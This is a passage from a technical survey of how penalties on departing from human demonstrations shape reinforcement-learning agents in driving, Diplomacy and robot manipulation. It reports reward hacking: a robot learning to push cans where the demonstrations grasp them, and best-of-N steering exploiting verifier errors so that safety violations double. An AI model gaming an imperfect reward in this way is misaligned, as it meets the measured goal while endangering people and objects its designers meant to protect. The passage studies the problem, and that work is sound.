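The driving and Diplomacy penalties measure departure from human behaviour in opposite directions. Diplomacy uses D(π‖τ), which grows without limit if the agent regularly takes an action whose probability under the human model is close to zero. Driving uses D(τ‖π), which mainly penalises the agent for giving low probability to actions that humans take.

Suppose a car copies the human model half the time and otherwise performs a manoeuvre to which the model gives zero probability. The Diplomacy penalty would be infinite. The driving penalty is ln 2, or 0.69, and with the weight of 0.075 used in 2026 it adds only 0.05 per step to the training loss. Jacob and colleagues report that the choice of direction wasn't critical for their goals of strength and resemblance to human play, but it would be for a designer who wants to rule out acts that no human driver would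 commit.

The driving penalty also compares only actions, so it doesn't penalise the car for reaching unusual situations. This helps explain how the agents could improve so much on their base policy. The 2026 imitator trained on 30 minutes of data arrived safely in 37% of replay scenes, and the agent trained to stay close to it did so in 97%.

### Pushing instead of grasping

In *SimpleVLA-RL*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2025) trained OpenVLA-OFT, a vision-language-action model, on demonstrations of robot manipulation tasks. They then continued with reinforcement learning, using a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. They left out the usual KL penalty, which would have kept the model close to the behaviour it learned from the demonstrations, because the penalty uses memory and time and may keep the model from exploring new behaviour. They also made the model's choices more random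 during reinforcement learning.

| Test | After demonstrations | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, 500 demonstrations per group of ten tasks | 91.0% | 99.1% |
| LIBERO, one demonstration per task | 48.9% | 96.9% |
| RoboTwin 2.0, 12 two-armed tasks | 38.3% | 68.8% |
| Four tasks on a real robot | 17.5% | 38.5% |

In one RoboTwin task, a robot has to move a can next to a pot. Every demonstration shows the robot grasping the can, carrying it and putting it down. After reinforcement learning, the model sometimes pushed the can across the table instead. It also learned to push in a task that requires placing one object beside another. Li and colleagues call this "pushcut" and present it as a discovery, comparable to a language model finding a new way to reason.

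A successful push receives the same reward as a successful grasp, so pushing presumably spread because it failed less often. Success on the can task rose from 28% to 61%, though the paper doesn't report how many of those successes were pushes. Pushing a sealed can is fine, but an open can of paint might tip over. The reward is the same in both cases, and the demonstrations don't show whether people grasped the can for a reason or out of habit.

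The experiments don't show whether a penalty would have prevented the pushing, because Li and colleagues did not test removing it separately, but the exponential rule gives a rough idea. Suppose the demonstration-trained model pushes once in 1,000 attempts, and pushing succeeds 60% of the time and grasping 30%. With a penalty on whole attempts, the best policy pushes 2% of the time at λ = 0.1, 29% at λ = 0.05 and 96% at λ = 0.03. A designer who wanted to keep the grasp would need a fairly strong penalty, which would also hold back useful improvements.

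The demonstrations still mattered as a starting point. On five RoboTwin tasks, a model trained without task demonstrations had a 0% success rate before and after reinforcement learning, because it never received a reward to learn from. Reinforcement learning raised the success rate from 7% to 25% for a model trained on 100 demonstrations, and from 28% to 50% for one trained on 1,000.

*VLA-RL* (2025) reports a milder change in how the robot performed tasks on LIBERO, where episodes grew steadily shorter during training. *Many Ways to Succeed* (2026) deliberately encourages departures from human behaviour by rewarding a robot for succeeding in several different ways, in the hope that a wider repertoire will help in unfamiliar situations.

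### Keeping the demonstrated manner

Other groups have tried to keep what the robot learned from demonstrations. In *Learning Asynchronous Upper-body Task-space Trajectory Tracking Policy for Humanoid Robots* (2026), the task specifies where a humanoid's upper body should go but not how its legs should move. Plain reinforcement learning could meet that goal with abnormal leg movements, so the method penalises the squared difference between the new policy's actions and those of the pretrained policy. It adds a similar penalty on the positions of selected body parts.

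*RLMM-Flow* (2026) freezes a policy for a wheeled robot with an arm and trains only the codes that steer it, much as ASE does for simulated characters. Changing the actions directly brought only small gains and could make the motion less smooth. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) has a model practise in simulation but keeps training it on real demonstrations so that it still works on a physical robot. Both use the demonstrated way of moving mainly to improve performance.

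A robot can become less safe as selection among its candidate actions gets stronger, even when every candidate comes from a policy trained on demonstrations. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies robots that draw N candidate actions from such a policy and carry out the one that a verifier (a program that predicts rewards) rates highest. No action is more than N times as likely as under the original policy, a limit much like a quantiliser's. At N = 50, the KL divergence from the original policy is at most 2.9 nats per decision.

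This wasn't enough when the verifier made certain errors. When the robot had to place a banana, raising N from 5 to 50 increased safety violations from 40% to 80%, although the robot completed the task every time. In a group of tasks about human safety, raising N from 30 to 75 increased violations from 10% to 18% and lowered safe completion from 82% to 70%. The paper selected these cases because they show the effect strongly, so they don't indicate how common it is.

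### When resemblance to humans paid off

The 2024 driving study offers the best test of why human-likeness helps, because the same policies drove with two kinds of partner. On new scenes, the human term raised goal completion by one percentage point when the cars drove among copies of themselves and by nine when they drove among recorded humans. Most of the gain therefore came from fitting in with people. DORA's trouble with six humans suggests the same. A robot moving a can on a table gains nothing from moving it the way a person would expect, unless someone is standing nearby.

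Human data also helped where the reward left out something the designers cared about, as with the speeding cars. This benefit doesn't require a partner, and it is the one that matters for using demonstrations as a constraint. It is harder to detect, because the agent's score may stay the same or fall. If Cornelisse and colleagues had reported only safe arrivals, the human term would have seemed to have no effect.

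Staying close to human behaviour may help coordination less as agents get better at predicting people, because an agent that predicts people well can often coordinate with them without behaving as they do. When Cornelisse and colleagues trained cars directly among recorded drivers, the at-fault collision rate with those drivers was 0.2% to 0.3%, lower than with the human term. However, the same cars did worse than self-play cars when they met copies of themselves. BRBot, which had no penalty on its own moves, scored 23% against humans, within the margin of error of Diplodocus's score.

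An agent that starts from human behaviour can still drift away from it. DNVI started as a human imitator but trained without a penalty for departing from human behaviour, and its predictions of human moves got worse as training went on. Its final score against a human-like planner was also far below that of Diplodocus-High, which kept the penalty throughout training.
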